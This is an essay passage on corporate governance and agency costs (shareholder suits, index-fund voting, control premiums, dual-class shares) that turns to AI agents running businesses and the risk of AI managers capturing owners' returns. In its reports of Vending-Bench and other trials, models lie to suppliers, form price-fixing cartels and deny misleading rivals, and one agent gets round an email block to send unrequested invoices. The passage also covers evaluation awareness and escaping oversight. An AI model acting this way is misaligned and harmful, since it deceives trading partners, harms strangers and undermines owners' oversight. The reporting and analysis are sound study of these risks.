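Public companies have to publish audited accounts, which makes simple theft much harder than it was on a Jamaican plantation. But an auditor mainly checks whether the accounts give a fair picture of what the company earned, owns and owes, not whether it spent its money well. If managers pay $3 billion for a business worth $2 billion because they want to run a larger company, the accounts can still record the purchase accurately. Managers also supply many of the estimates that auditors check, such as how much customers will eventually repay. The Medici had the same difficulty with the debts on their Lyon branch's balance sheet.

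Directors also have a legal duty to act carefully and in the company's interest. Courts are reluctant to overrule an honest business decision, even a bad one, so the duty is more useful against self-dealing than against waste. If the directors will not sue themselves or a dominant shareholder, another shareholder can bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, but any damages go to the company. Someone with $10,000 of stock in a $10 billion company would gain only $100 from a suit that recovered $100 million, so such cases depend on lawyers who hope to earn a fee. Those lawyers may agree to settlements that benefit themselves more than the shareholders.

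In March 2025, Delaware, long the most popular legal home for US companies, made some of these suits harder to win. A new law, SB 21, created "safe harbors" for deals in which a director or controlling shareholder has a personal interest. A controlling shareholder is protected from damages if informed, disinterested directors or minority shareholders approve the deal, though some deals need both approvals (Larkin, Micheletti and colleagues, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions*, 2026). The law also limits shareholders' demands for company records (Cooley, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21!*, 2026).

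Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the law on 27 February 2026. Debevoise welcomes the greater certainty for companies planning such deals in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026). Bell, Kristy and colleagues, in *Open for Business*, mention fears that companies were leaving Delaware, which gave the state a competitive reason to act. They also note that the court let the law apply retroactively, so some shareholders lost a right to sue that they had when they bought their stock. How much they lost depends on whether directors who owe their seats to a controlling shareholder will reject a bad deal he proposes.

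Texas, which wants to attract companies from Delaware, went further. Its SB 29 of 2025 lets a public company require shareholders to own up to 3 per cent of its stock before they can bring a derivative suit, according to National Law Review's *New Entity Governance Legislation Passed Texas Legislature*. *Derivative Suits* (2026) reports that a district court has upheld such a threshold. A second law, SB 1057, lets some companies restrict shareholder proposals. According to Seyfarth, the shareholder or group making a proposal must have held $1 million of stock or 3 per cent of the votes for six months, and must solicit the holders of at least 67 per cent of the voting power.

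SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, adopted the 3 per cent rule before it sold shares to the public in June 2026. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* calculates that, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a shareholder would need about $37 billion of stock to bring a derivative suit. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026) reports that the company's bylaws also require arbitration of shareholder disputes and waive class actions and jury trials.

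Bloomberg Government's *Texas Business Reforms Show Shareholder Democracy Is Thriving* defends the Texas laws, arguing that the threshold protects shareholders from litigants with no meaningful stake and noting that deals with insiders must still be fair or have disinterested approval. The first argument is reasonable for a company worth $100 million, where 3 per cent costs $3 million. At SpaceX the rule excludes almost everyone except Musk and a few very large investors, and a duty of fairness protects shareholders much less if hardly any of them can enforce it.

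### Votes and index funds

Shareholders rarely vote against managers. Resolutions that managers proposed at US companies won an average of 95.6 per cent support in 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026). Many resolutions are routine, and managers have little reason to propose one they expect to lose, so this support does not prove that the shareholders were careless.

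The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Say on Pay 2025 Proxy Voting Review of Large Asset Managers* (2026) cites a study in which about 71 per cent of retail shareholders and 9 per cent of institutions did not vote their shares. It also reports that the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street are the top shareholders in more than three-quarters of S&P 500 companies and together hold 15 to 16 per cent of the index. If retail investors own 30 per cent of a company, institutions own the rest, and both groups vote at those rates, about 72 per cent of the shares will be voted, and funds that vote 16 per cent of the shares will cast about 22 per cent of the votes.

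These firms run mainly index funds, which buy every share in an index instead of choosing among companies. Their customers are absentee owners who leave the voting to a fund manager, who in turn leaves the business to the company's executives. Harvard Magazine's *Index funds defer to corporate management* (2020) describes the law professor Lucian Bebchuk's finding that index funds often vote against their own investors' financial interests.

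Fund managers' fees give them little reason to supervise companies closely. Suppose a fund manager's customers own 8 per cent of a $50 billion company, and closer supervision would raise its value by 1 per cent. The customers would gain $40 million. At a fee of 0.05 per cent a year, the manager would gain only $20,000 a year, which would not pay for one analyst. Rival funds that own the same company would also gain, without spending anything. According to Universal Asset Owners (2026), critics also argue that opposing executives is bad for a fund manager's business, because those executives help decide which funds their employees' pension plans use.

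The three firms' votes fit this argument. Semafor's *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* reports that when dissident shareholders nominated rival directors, Vanguard supported 8.6 per cent of the nominees, State Street 11 per cent and BlackRock 14 per cent. But some of the nominees may have deserved to lose, and the three firms had helped activists win several prominent fights in the 2010s and early 2020s. In 2026 all three were splitting up the teams that deal with companies. The split may make their votes less uniform, but it does not by itself give them more reason to spend money on supervision.

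Index funds may still be a good bargain for savers. If an index fund charges 0.7 percentage points a year less than a fund that picks shares, and its lax supervision of companies costs the saver 0.3 points, the saver is 0.4 points better off. But the companies' managers still keep or waste the 0.3 points.

### Takeovers, pay and competition

If bad managers depress a company's share price, somebody can buy the company and replace them. But managers can waste a good deal before a takeover becomes profitable. Suppose a company is worth 80 under its present managers and would be worth 100 under good ones. If a bidder has to offer 25 per cent above the market price to persuade shareholders to sell, he pays 100 and gains nothing. Managers can also look for a friendlier buyer. When the financier Cyrus Eaton built up a stake in the steelmaker Youngstown Sheet & Tube, its managers tried to merge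 it with Bethlehem Steel, where, Means thought, most of them would have kept their jobs.

Companies also pay executives in shares, so that they lose money when shareholders do. But an executive who owns 1 per cent of the stock loses only $200,000 when he spends $20 million of the company's money on his own comfort. Share options, which give him the right to buy stock later at a set price, can also encourage bad risks. Suppose he has options to buy at today's price of 100, and a project is equally likely to move the price to 130 or 60. On average, shareholders lose 5 a share but he gains 15 an option, because he doesn't have to use his options if the price falls. The Medici's contract with Martelli in Venice had the same weakness.

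A $50 million executive pay package takes half a per cent of profit at a company earning $10 billion but a tenth at one earning $500 million. Outsiders can rarely tell how much of such a package is agency rent. National Law Review (2026) reports that SpaceX's board granted Musk one billion performance-based shares that depend partly on colonising Mars. The other shareholders might not mind the cost if Mars were colonised, but Musk already owned a huge stake and may not have needed the extra incentive.

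Competition limits waste as well, since a company with high costs may lose its customers to a cheaper rival. VoxEU's *The role of blockholders in governance* argues that if shareholders were as scattered and powerless as Berle and Means thought, privately held firms would have driven public companies out of business. This is a good reason to doubt that managers take most of the profit. But a company with a valuable patent or a famous brand can waste a great deal and still survive. And strong competition may punish bad managers by bankrupting the company, in which case the shareholders lose their money too.

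### What buyers pay for control

Someone who owns a fifth of a company has a much better reason to supervise its managers than an index fund does. *Blockholders*, by Edmans and Holderness, surveys the ways such shareholders can influence a company. But a shareholder powerful enough to control managers may also be able to take money for himself, for example by making the company buy supplies at inflated prices from another business he owns. *Corporate Governance, Economic Entrenchment and Growth*, by Morck, Wolfenzon and Yeung (2004), describes families outside the US and Britain who control large companies with little of their own money invested. They use chains of holding companies and shares with extra votes, much like the devices Means found in 1929.

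Controlling shareholders rarely admit to such gains, so Dyck and Zingales (2002), in *Private Benefits of Control*, looked at what buyers paid for control. Every share brings the same dividend, so a buyer who pays more than the market price per share for a controlling stake presumably expects to get something from control that other shareholders do not. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares trading at $10, and someone pays $14 each for a controlling stake of 350. The premium is $1,400, or 14 per cent of the company's $10,000 market value.

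That was also the average in their study of 412 sales of control in 39 countries between 1990 and 2000. Country averages ranged from –4 per cent to 65 per cent. The average was the same in the version they published in 2004, which used 393 sales.

If the market price reflects what all shareholders receive in proportion to their shares, a premium of 14 on a market value of 100 means the controlling shareholder takes 14 out of a total of 114, or about 12 per cent. All shareholders, including him, share the remaining 88 per cent or so. In the country with the highest premium, they would share about 61 per cent.

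These figures could be too high, because some buyers pay for prestige or political influence that costs other shareholders nothing. They could also be too low, because a controlling shareholder who gains $1 million from a bad investment may cost the company $5 million. And they don't measure what hired managers take at companies where nobody has a controlling stake to sell. Still, a buyer risks his own money on his estimate of what control is worth, so the premium is better evidence than shareholders' complaints. Guardado used the prices of Spanish colonial offices for the same reason.

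### Founders with extra votes

Company founders increasingly keep control after selling most of the stock. According to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, 41 per cent of companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

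Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, argue that giving a founder most of the votes solves the problem Berle and Means described, in which hired executives gained control because shareholders were scattered. This is a sound answer to the danger of hired managers, but the founder could still serve himself. That risk depends largely on how much of the company he still owns.

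Musk was due to hold 42.5 per cent of SpaceX's equity and 83.8 per cent of its votes, according to To Vima's *SpaceX IPO Is Designed to Keep Musk in Absolute Control*. If a founder with that equity stake moved $100 million from the company to a business he owned outright, he would bear $42.5 million of the loss and make a net gain of $57.5 million. With a 2 per cent stake, his net gain would be $98 million.

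The AI company Anthropic, which filed to go public in October 2026, separates votes from ownership even more sharply. Its seven founders will jointly control a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters and no right to dividends. They also own ordinary shares, about 10 per cent of the company judging by Lichtenberg's figures. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2 per cent. Their power has some limits. A separate trust with no financial stake elects a majority of the board. If most of the founders cannot agree, their special share follows the public's vote, and it disappears if fewer than three of them remain in the group for 90 days.

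In Ritter's data, technology companies with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks since 1980 by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. But the founders' extra votes may not have caused the higher returns, because investors are most likely to accept shares with weak voting rights when a founder's business already looks exceptional. Three years is also too short to show what happens when a founder loses interest or judgement and nobody can remove him.

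Investors who expect a founder to take part of the profit can protect themselves by paying less for the shares. If they expect him to take 12 per cent, shares otherwise worth $100 should sell for $88, and the founder bears the cost when he sells. Investors lose only if he takes more than they expected, or if the law later makes it easier for him to take more.

### Why shareholders keep more in some countries

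Dyck and Zingales (2004) also tested why control was worth more in some countries than in others. Legal protection for shareholders mattered, but media pressure and strict tax enforcement seemed to matter most when they compared several explanations together. With only 39 countries, they could not fully separate the effects of these factors from those of other things that well-governed countries have in common.

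The result for taxes makes sense, because a tax office has a claim on company profits and the power to investigate them. Suppose a controlling shareholder makes the company sell goods worth $100 million to his private firm for $80 million. The company's taxable profit falls by $20 million, so at a tax rate of 25 per cent it pays $5 million less in tax. If the private firm is in a country with lower taxes, the tax office has a good reason to challenge the price. Other shareholders benefit from the challenge without suing or organising a vote. A tax inspector would be much less useful against an executive whose excessive salary appears in the accounts, but a newspaper could embarrass the directors who approved it.

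This gives some reason to hope that shareholders in Delaware and Texas companies will keep most of their income even though suing has become harder. Future sales of controlling stakes will help test this, because buyers should start paying larger premiums for control of companies in those states if the new laws let controlling shareholders take more.

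## What do AI systems do when they are put in charge of a business?

The managers in all the earlier cases were people, who could spend what they took. Since 2025 a few small companies have put AI agents in charge of businesses. These agents are language models connected to tools such as email, a web browser and a bank account, so that they can work for days without instructions. An agent has no family to support or estate to buy, but it can still cost its owner money.

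Most of the evidence so far concerns AI agents that run a business incompetently or cheat outsiders. These cases are easiest to judge by who loses. If an agent runs the business badly, the owner loses and nobody need gain. If it cheats suppliers or customers, they lose and the owner usually gains, at least for a while. An agent resembles a steward enriching himself only in cases of diversion, when it spends the owner's money on some other end or gives him false results.

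### Fifteen businesses and twelve sales

On 30 November 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, had three leading models work on five businesses each, with $1,000 per business. The models had to think up the businesses themselves. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a website, email and a way to take payments. The models could not send unsolicited messages, and they had to deliver within 24 hours, give refunds readily and sell something that a customer could not get by asking a chatbot.

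After 77 hours, all fifteen businesses had lost money. The table combines the losses listed in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench) with the revenue Faisal reports. Spending is revenue plus losses.

| Model (developer) | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $203 |
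| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $256 |

Astra came first without selling anything because Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit, and Astra spent the least. Andon Labs wrote that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy", and a model that had left all $5,000 in the bank would have beaten all three. Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising, and it read the 24-hour rule so literally that it turned away paying customers.

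Fable's businesses came closer to being worth something. One of them, Rescheck Desk, sold four energy-code reports to builders for $316 and lost $134. Another sold two orders of funeral programmes for $338 and lost $503. Across its five businesses, Fable spent about $156 per sale and took in about $63. Of the people who clicked on its advertisements, 1.7 per cent bought something, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. At 4 per cent, the same spending would have brought in roughly $1,640, and the five businesses would almost have broken even. An owner who planned to keep a business for years might reasonably prefer Fable to Astra.

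The owner bore these losses, which came from poor management. There was also some minor dishonesty towards outsiders during the trial. Gemini twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity".

### A year with a vending machine

Advertising rarely pays for itself in three days, so MMM-Bench shows little about how a model would manage an established business. An older Andon Labs test, *Vending-Bench 2*, simulates a whole year. The model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. It has to find wholesalers, haggle with them by email, set prices and keep the machine stocked. It also pays a fee of $2 a day, and the run ends early if it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to overcharge, others go out of business,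 and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs.

*AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in mid-November 2026 with $16,484, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $15,515. According to the research group Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000. The best model finished with about a quarter of that amount.

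That does not make the person a better choice for the owner, because the person would have to be paid. A year's run with GPT-6 Astra costs about $810 in OpenAI fees and would leave the owner about $14,700. A skilled person who charged $50,000 for the year would leave the owner $13,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the person, who could look after several machines. But it shows why an owner might knowingly choose a mediocre manager that costs so little.

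Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, with $9,628. It recognised that it was being tested and wrote that it remembered details from the paper describing the test. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and customers' complaints were test questions. These suspicions were partly correct, since the published rules include warnings about dishonest suppliers and sudden refund demands. It placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid 40 per cent more for the same goods. Andon Labs thought the poor result was only partly due to the model's reluctance to take risks, and that its bad memory also contributed.

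### Lies to suppliers and cartels with rivals

Several models raised their balances by deceiving the people they traded with. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its written reasoning shows that it made the number up. This rule is sensible because models often misremember prices.

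In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused. The new supplier matched the false price, which would have saved the owner 35 cents on every soda at the supplier's expense. In another run, Opus 5.5 cut the prices it had really paid by about 21% and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged. It also claimed that a three-week relationship had lasted months.

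The competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several models' vending machines at the same location. In the arena, GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 ended with 12 to 27 per cent less on average than they had made alone. Models can email each other, and some have done so to fix prices. Futurism reports that Claude formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Claude also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it.

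The models broke price-fixing agreements they had made with each other. In one set of games, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 broke one. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against it, but later proposed similar arrangements. Over six games, Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 in total.

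Behavior varied a good deal between models, even those from the same company. The balances below are from the solo version.

| Model | Balance | Conduct reported by Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about 30 times; lied to suppliers and refused refunds |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
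| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments as a policy |

Newer models also did not consistently behave better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that formed fewer cartels than its predecessors and generally behaved better, but earned less. Its successor in these tests, Claude Fable 5, returned to deceptive bargaining. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship". In the company's other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. An owner whose supplier replaces one model with another is in effect hiring a new manager, and the old model's record may be a poor guide to how the new one will behave.

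The scores are only weak evidence that honesty costs the owner money. Astra never lied and made more than any other model in the table. Opus 5.5 made about $1,900 less than Opus 5, but giving up cartels cannot explain the difference, because the scores come from the solo version, which has no rivals to collude with.

In all these cases the model was working for its owner. It was told that it would be judged solely on its bank balance, so a lie that saved money improved its score and a refund lowered it. An owner who gave a human manager the same instructions could expect some of the same behaviour. In a real business, that behaviour might also harm the owner later, since regulators can fine a company for price-fixing and a supplier who discovers an invented quote may refuse to deal with it again. The East India Company's shareholders paid for a war that began with their servants' abuse of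 customs passes, although the servants had kept the profits from that abuse.

### A shop, a café and unsolicited invoices

Andon Labs' agents have also run businesses that had to pay for premises and staff. The company wrote in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its employees regularly stepped in to help. The agents often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that one AI-run vending machine went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked it into giving away its whole stock. It also summarises a visit by the news site SFGATE to a San Francisco shop that had no customers and was losing money fast.

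Andon Labs' café in Stockholm started better. The company signed the lease and gave an agent named Mona a budget and full authority over operations. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described the café's first two weeks cheerfully. But some early customers presumably came for the novelty, and even strong sales are profitable only if they more than cover rent, wages and stock.

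Bottleneck Labs, another company that tests agents, published fuller accounts of a trial in the summer of 2026. It gave each of seven models $300, a computer, a bank account and 72 hours, and told them to make as much money as they could. Its *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports the result.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Money at the start | $2,100 |
| Money at the end | $1,740 |
| Cost of running the models | about $2,800 |
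| Revenue from customers | $0 |

Bottleneck's models cost nearly eight times as much to run as the $360 they spent. MMM-Bench's published losses leave out the cost of running its models. If that cost had been about $400 per business, the same as for each Bottleneck model over a similar period, the average loss would have been about $580 instead of $183. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because prices and usage vary so much between models.

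The agents behaved worst towards strangers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 set up a service that checked computer code for faults and emailed the owners of public projects. When its email provider blocked it, it used the payment company Stripe, which delivers invoices by email, to send 50 invoices for work nobody had ordered. They ranged from $49 to $599 and totalled $12,350. Grok 4.5 collected job seekers' addresses from an online forum to sell them rewritten CVs, and one job seeker complained of receiving about three messages a day. Grok also sent $81 of unsolicited invoices. When Bottleneck Labs learned of this, it stopped both agents and voided the invoices.

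If the recipients had paid, Qwen would have had by far the best results of the seven, and an owner who looked only at his bank account might have rewarded it.

### Did any agent work against its owner?

Few cases in these trials resemble a steward enriching himself, and none is clear. The nearest comes from an earlier experiment, Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*. The company gave an agent called Saul a working iPhone app, $350 and 24 hours to make the business grow as much as possible. Saul improved the code but could not get past the checks that advertising sites and forums use to block automated users. As the deadline approached, it spent $99.50 of its owner's money on a campaign with 50 paid testers to raise the number of users, and it set up the campaign to encourage them to buy the app.

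The app had 61 users at the start and 66 at the end, and it earned no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs put the total loss at $447. If the plan had fully worked, the owner would have seen 50 new users at about $2 each and might have invested more in an app that few people wanted. An overseer in Jamaica who forced one very large sugar crop to build his reputation misled his employer in much the same way, but he hoped to get a better job. Saul had nothing comparable to gain. It had found a poor way to satisfy an instruction that did not specify what kind of growth the owner wanted.

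Other episodes are weaker evidence. In the seven-agent trial, Grok paid itself $5. Reporting this as a sale would have been false, but Grok may only have been checking that the payment page worked. Most of the agents slept for most of their 72 hours, and Meta's Muse once slept for more than 40 hours in a row. A human manager who did this would be taking leisure at his employer's expense, but an agent gets no leisure from sleeping and uses less paid computing time.

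The agents that gave away stock to please customers are harder to classify. They may have misjudged what would make money, or their training may have made them agreeable even when it hurt the owner. If training was the cause, they were serving an end other than the owner's, though they kept nothing for themselves. The owner would still want to know the cause, because practice might cure bad judgement, but an overly agreeable agent could give away more of his property as he put more under its management.

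Trials like these also give a model little opportunity to falsify its accounts. In Vending-Bench the testers read the bank balance directly, so a model gains nothing by overstating its earnings. Lionetto de' Rossi could deceive the Medici about the profits at Lyon because they relied on him to say which debts would be repaid. An agent that values its own stock, estimates its own bad debts and writes the owner's monthly report would have similar opportunities to deceive the owner.

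### Limited ability or good conduct?

An absence of theft is reassuring only if the agent could have stolen. Hiding a theft from an owner for months takes planning, and most of the agents in the real-money trials could not make a single sale. If owners are safe mostly because agents are not yet capable of taking much, owners will become less safe as agents improve, unless training and supervision improve too. Agents are improving quickly. Grok 4.3 finished its simulated year with $35, and Grok 4.7 with more than $10,000.

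A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave differently from one that does not. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 that looked for such suspicions in the model's internal workings. The suspicions appeared to influence a substantial choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts, up from 32 per cent for Opus 5. Anthropic gave little indication of whether they made the model behave better or worse. A model might be honest because it thinks somebody is watching, or lie to a supplier because it thinks the supplier is imaginary. The real-money trials partly address the second possibility, since Qwen's invoices went to real people.

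The amounts at stake were also very small. An MMM-Bench agent that took everything would have had $1,000, and the testers could have stopped it within hours. Portinari had run the Bruges branch for years before his loans to Charles the Bold ruined it, and Peter Walter needed a long career to acquire land through lending. No agent in these trials could lend to its owner, sign a long lease or make itself difficult to replace, so the trials do not test gain by contract or displacement, or whether AI managers could capture owners' returns over decades.

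Fifteen businesses are too few to rule out even fairly common theft. If one AI-run business in ten diverted money, a group of fifteen would contain no case about one time in five. That assumes the fifteen are independent, but only three models ran them, so they provide less evidence than fifteen separate managers would. The testers also watched far more closely than most owners could. Bottleneck Labs recorded every message and all 27,053 actions that its seven agents took in three days, and it still learned about the spam from the people who received it.

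## Could AI managers capture the returns of human owners?

The AI agents tested so far have mostly handled small sums. If AI systems replaced most workers, much more would depend on these agents, because people would need an income other than wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of US output for over a century. One hope is that people could live instead on the profits of firms that AI systems run, as landlords once lived on rents.

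Even if every AI manager were honest, not everyone would benefit. Trammell and Patel (2025) report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the wealthiest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of the public stock that households hold, while the poorer half own 1 per cent. Most people would still need a share of somebody else's profits, through taxes or gifts.

The main objection is that a share certificate gives its owner little power over a manager who knows far more about the business. Shareholders of large companies already have this problem with human executives. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to get worse, because AI systems may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise. In their milder scenario, people stay rich but lose influence as AI systems direct more of the economy. In the worse one, people struggle to afford land, energy and food even though the economy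 looks wealthy.

### A leak of 1 per cent

Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital is not enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Other people built the factories and railways, and farmland became a smaller part of a much larger economy, so the aristocrats could lose power without their stewards stealing from them.

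Small, steady losses can have the same effect. If owners lose 1 per cent of their share of all capital in each round of investment, and whoever gains it reinvests it, the owners' share after *n* rounds is 0.99 to the power *n*. It falls below half after 69 rounds.

| Loss per round | Owners' share after 30 rounds | Rounds until owners hold less than half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 97% | 693 |
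| 1 per cent | 74% | 69 |
| 5 per cent | 21% | 14 |
| 10 per cent | 4% | 7 |

Owners can grow richer throughout, even as they lose influence. If total capital grows by 5 per cent a round, it will be 29 times as large after 69 rounds, so owners whose share has fallen from all of it to half will have more than 14 times what they started with.

The calculation's most important assumption is that AI systems can keep and reinvest the profit that leaks to them. If an AI manager wastes 1 per cent of each year's profit on pointless computing, its owner is poorer, but the AI accumulates no capital. If the money goes to customers as lower prices, people still have it. The outcome would also change if courts returned a tenth of all AI-held capital to human owners after each round. The AI share would then level off at about 8 per cent instead of approaching 100 per cent.

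### Are cleverer agents worse for owners?

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how people might lose control to AI without a sudden takeover, a scenario the economist Robin Hanson quotes at length in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. Machine learning works best on goals that are quick to measure, such as this quarter's profit, so in this scenario companies will pursue those far more effectively than goals that are hard to measure. Investors who want to do some good end up surrounded by advisers who persuade them that they have done it. Systems that seek influence may also come to dominate, and an automated company might "just take the money and run".

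Hanson replied that economists have studied agents extensively and have not found that smarter ones serve their principals worse, other things being equal. Problems arise when agents' actions are hidden, when results are noisy, and when agents are hard to replace or can easily act together. Agents in the standard models are already perfectly rational, and they usually take only modest rents. Hanson thinks it plausible that losses will grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work.

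An owner might do better with an AI manager even if it takes a larger share of the income. Suppose a human manager makes 100 and keeps 10, while an AI manager makes 300 and costs the owner 60. The AI manager takes twice as large a share, but the owner gets 240 instead of 90.

Hanson also asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen, and doubts that the child would be better off with less capable ministers. But Edward V was twelve when he inherited the English throne in 1483, and his uncle and protector, Richard, took it within three months. Adult kings also lost their thrones to ministers, so the case does not show that the gap in ability made the difference. However, Hanson's argument, like nearly all models of agency, assumes that somebody can enforce the contract, and no court could have enforced Edward's rights against Richard. Such models fit an Irish landlord better than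 a Kyoto temple with an armed steward on its land.

We can learn little about AI managers from the existing models. They usually assume that the owner knows every action the agent could take, even if he cannot see which one the agent takes. Very few include an owner who reasons less well than his agent, and their results often depend on fine details of the task. An economist could add a harmful action that the owner has never thought of, but the model would then predict harm only because the economist had added that action.

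These models also measure what an agent takes on the job, not what he does with the money afterwards. Christiano's scenario requires only ordinary agency rents, provided AI systems could save them. Hanson accepts that AI systems that earned pay might save it and eventually control most capital, but he treats this as a separate and well-known worry.

### How an AI manager differs from a steward

Owners have several advantages over an AI manager that they never had over Peter Walter or Simon Taylor. One is that an AI system has no legal right to own property, so it cannot buy the estate or lend its savings back to its employer. It could still control money through an account in someone else's name or a cryptocurrency wallet. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) reports that researchers already test whether AI agents can create such wallets and copy themselves.

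AI systems also have no known wish for private wealth. Kolt, a law professor, finds only limited, though growing, evidence that current agents pursue interests of their own. Developers can shape a model's motives in training, whereas an employer had to accept a steward's character as it was. But an owner still has to put his wishes into words, and no instruction covers everything. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an agent told to "resolve tickets quickly" may close customers' complaints without solving them.

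The owner of an AI-run firm can keep a record of every action his manager takes, which no medieval auditor had, but he would struggle to read it all. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents took an average of nearly 1,300 actions each per day. At that rate, a firm with 1,000 agents would produce about 1.3 million entries a day. Someone who read one every ten seconds for eight hours would get through 2,880, so the firm would need nearly 450 readers. It could use AI to pick out the suspicious entries, but the owner would then have to trust that system as well. Complete records also don't reveal an agent's motives. According to *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026), a principal could not reliably infer an agent's intentions even by seeing its internal states.

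AI managers should be easy to replace. An owner can switch to another model in an afternoon, while Japanese proprietors could not dismiss a jitō at all. Competition between models should also limit how much any of them can take. But an owner who cannot judge the work will not know when to switch. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes research suggesting that people put less effort into gathering information when an AI system usually makes the decision. A supervisor who has approved 500 good decisions in a row may not check the next one closely.

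### Pay that cannot motivate

High salaries, bonds and the threat of dismissal deterred human managers only because those managers had something to lose. These measures will not deter an AI agent that does not care about money or keeping its job. Incentive pay "has no purchase" on artificial agents, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

The same indifference removes the usual reason to steal. But an agent can waste its owner's resources without wanting wealth, as Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, shows with a model of the whole economy. In it, each firm's AI agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem the owner cares about. The agent values both the firm's profit and its own score on that task. If it diverts an amount *b*, it stops where

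m × (profit from one more unit of useful work) = ψ/(b₀ + b).

Here *m* is the fraction of profit that people can expect to keep, given the risk of a disaster that hits every firm. The right-hand side is the reward the agent gains by diverting one more unit, and it shrinks as *b* grows. The constants ψ and b₀ determine how attractive the score is.

Suppose ψ is 5, b₀ is 1 and a unit of useful work earns a profit of 1. With no risk of disaster, *m* is 1 and the agent diverts 4 units. If *m* falls to 0.8, diversion rises to 5.25, because useful work is now worth less while the score is worth the same. If *m* stays at 1 but a unit of useful work earns 1.25, diversion falls to 3.

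When agents throughout the economy divert capacity, firms have less useful AI work to combine with labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful work more profitable, which encourages agents to divert less. But diversion also raises the risk of disaster, which encourages them to divert more. Pinter finds that an economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. In the simplest version of the model, only wages restrain diversion, so the restraint would presumably be weaker in an economy where firms hired few people.

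To estimate the likely size of the problem, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible figures. Their central answers implied that AI managers would divert fairly little of the owners' returns. This is weak evidence because the models were assessing AI systems like themselves.

### When the auditor is a copy of the manager

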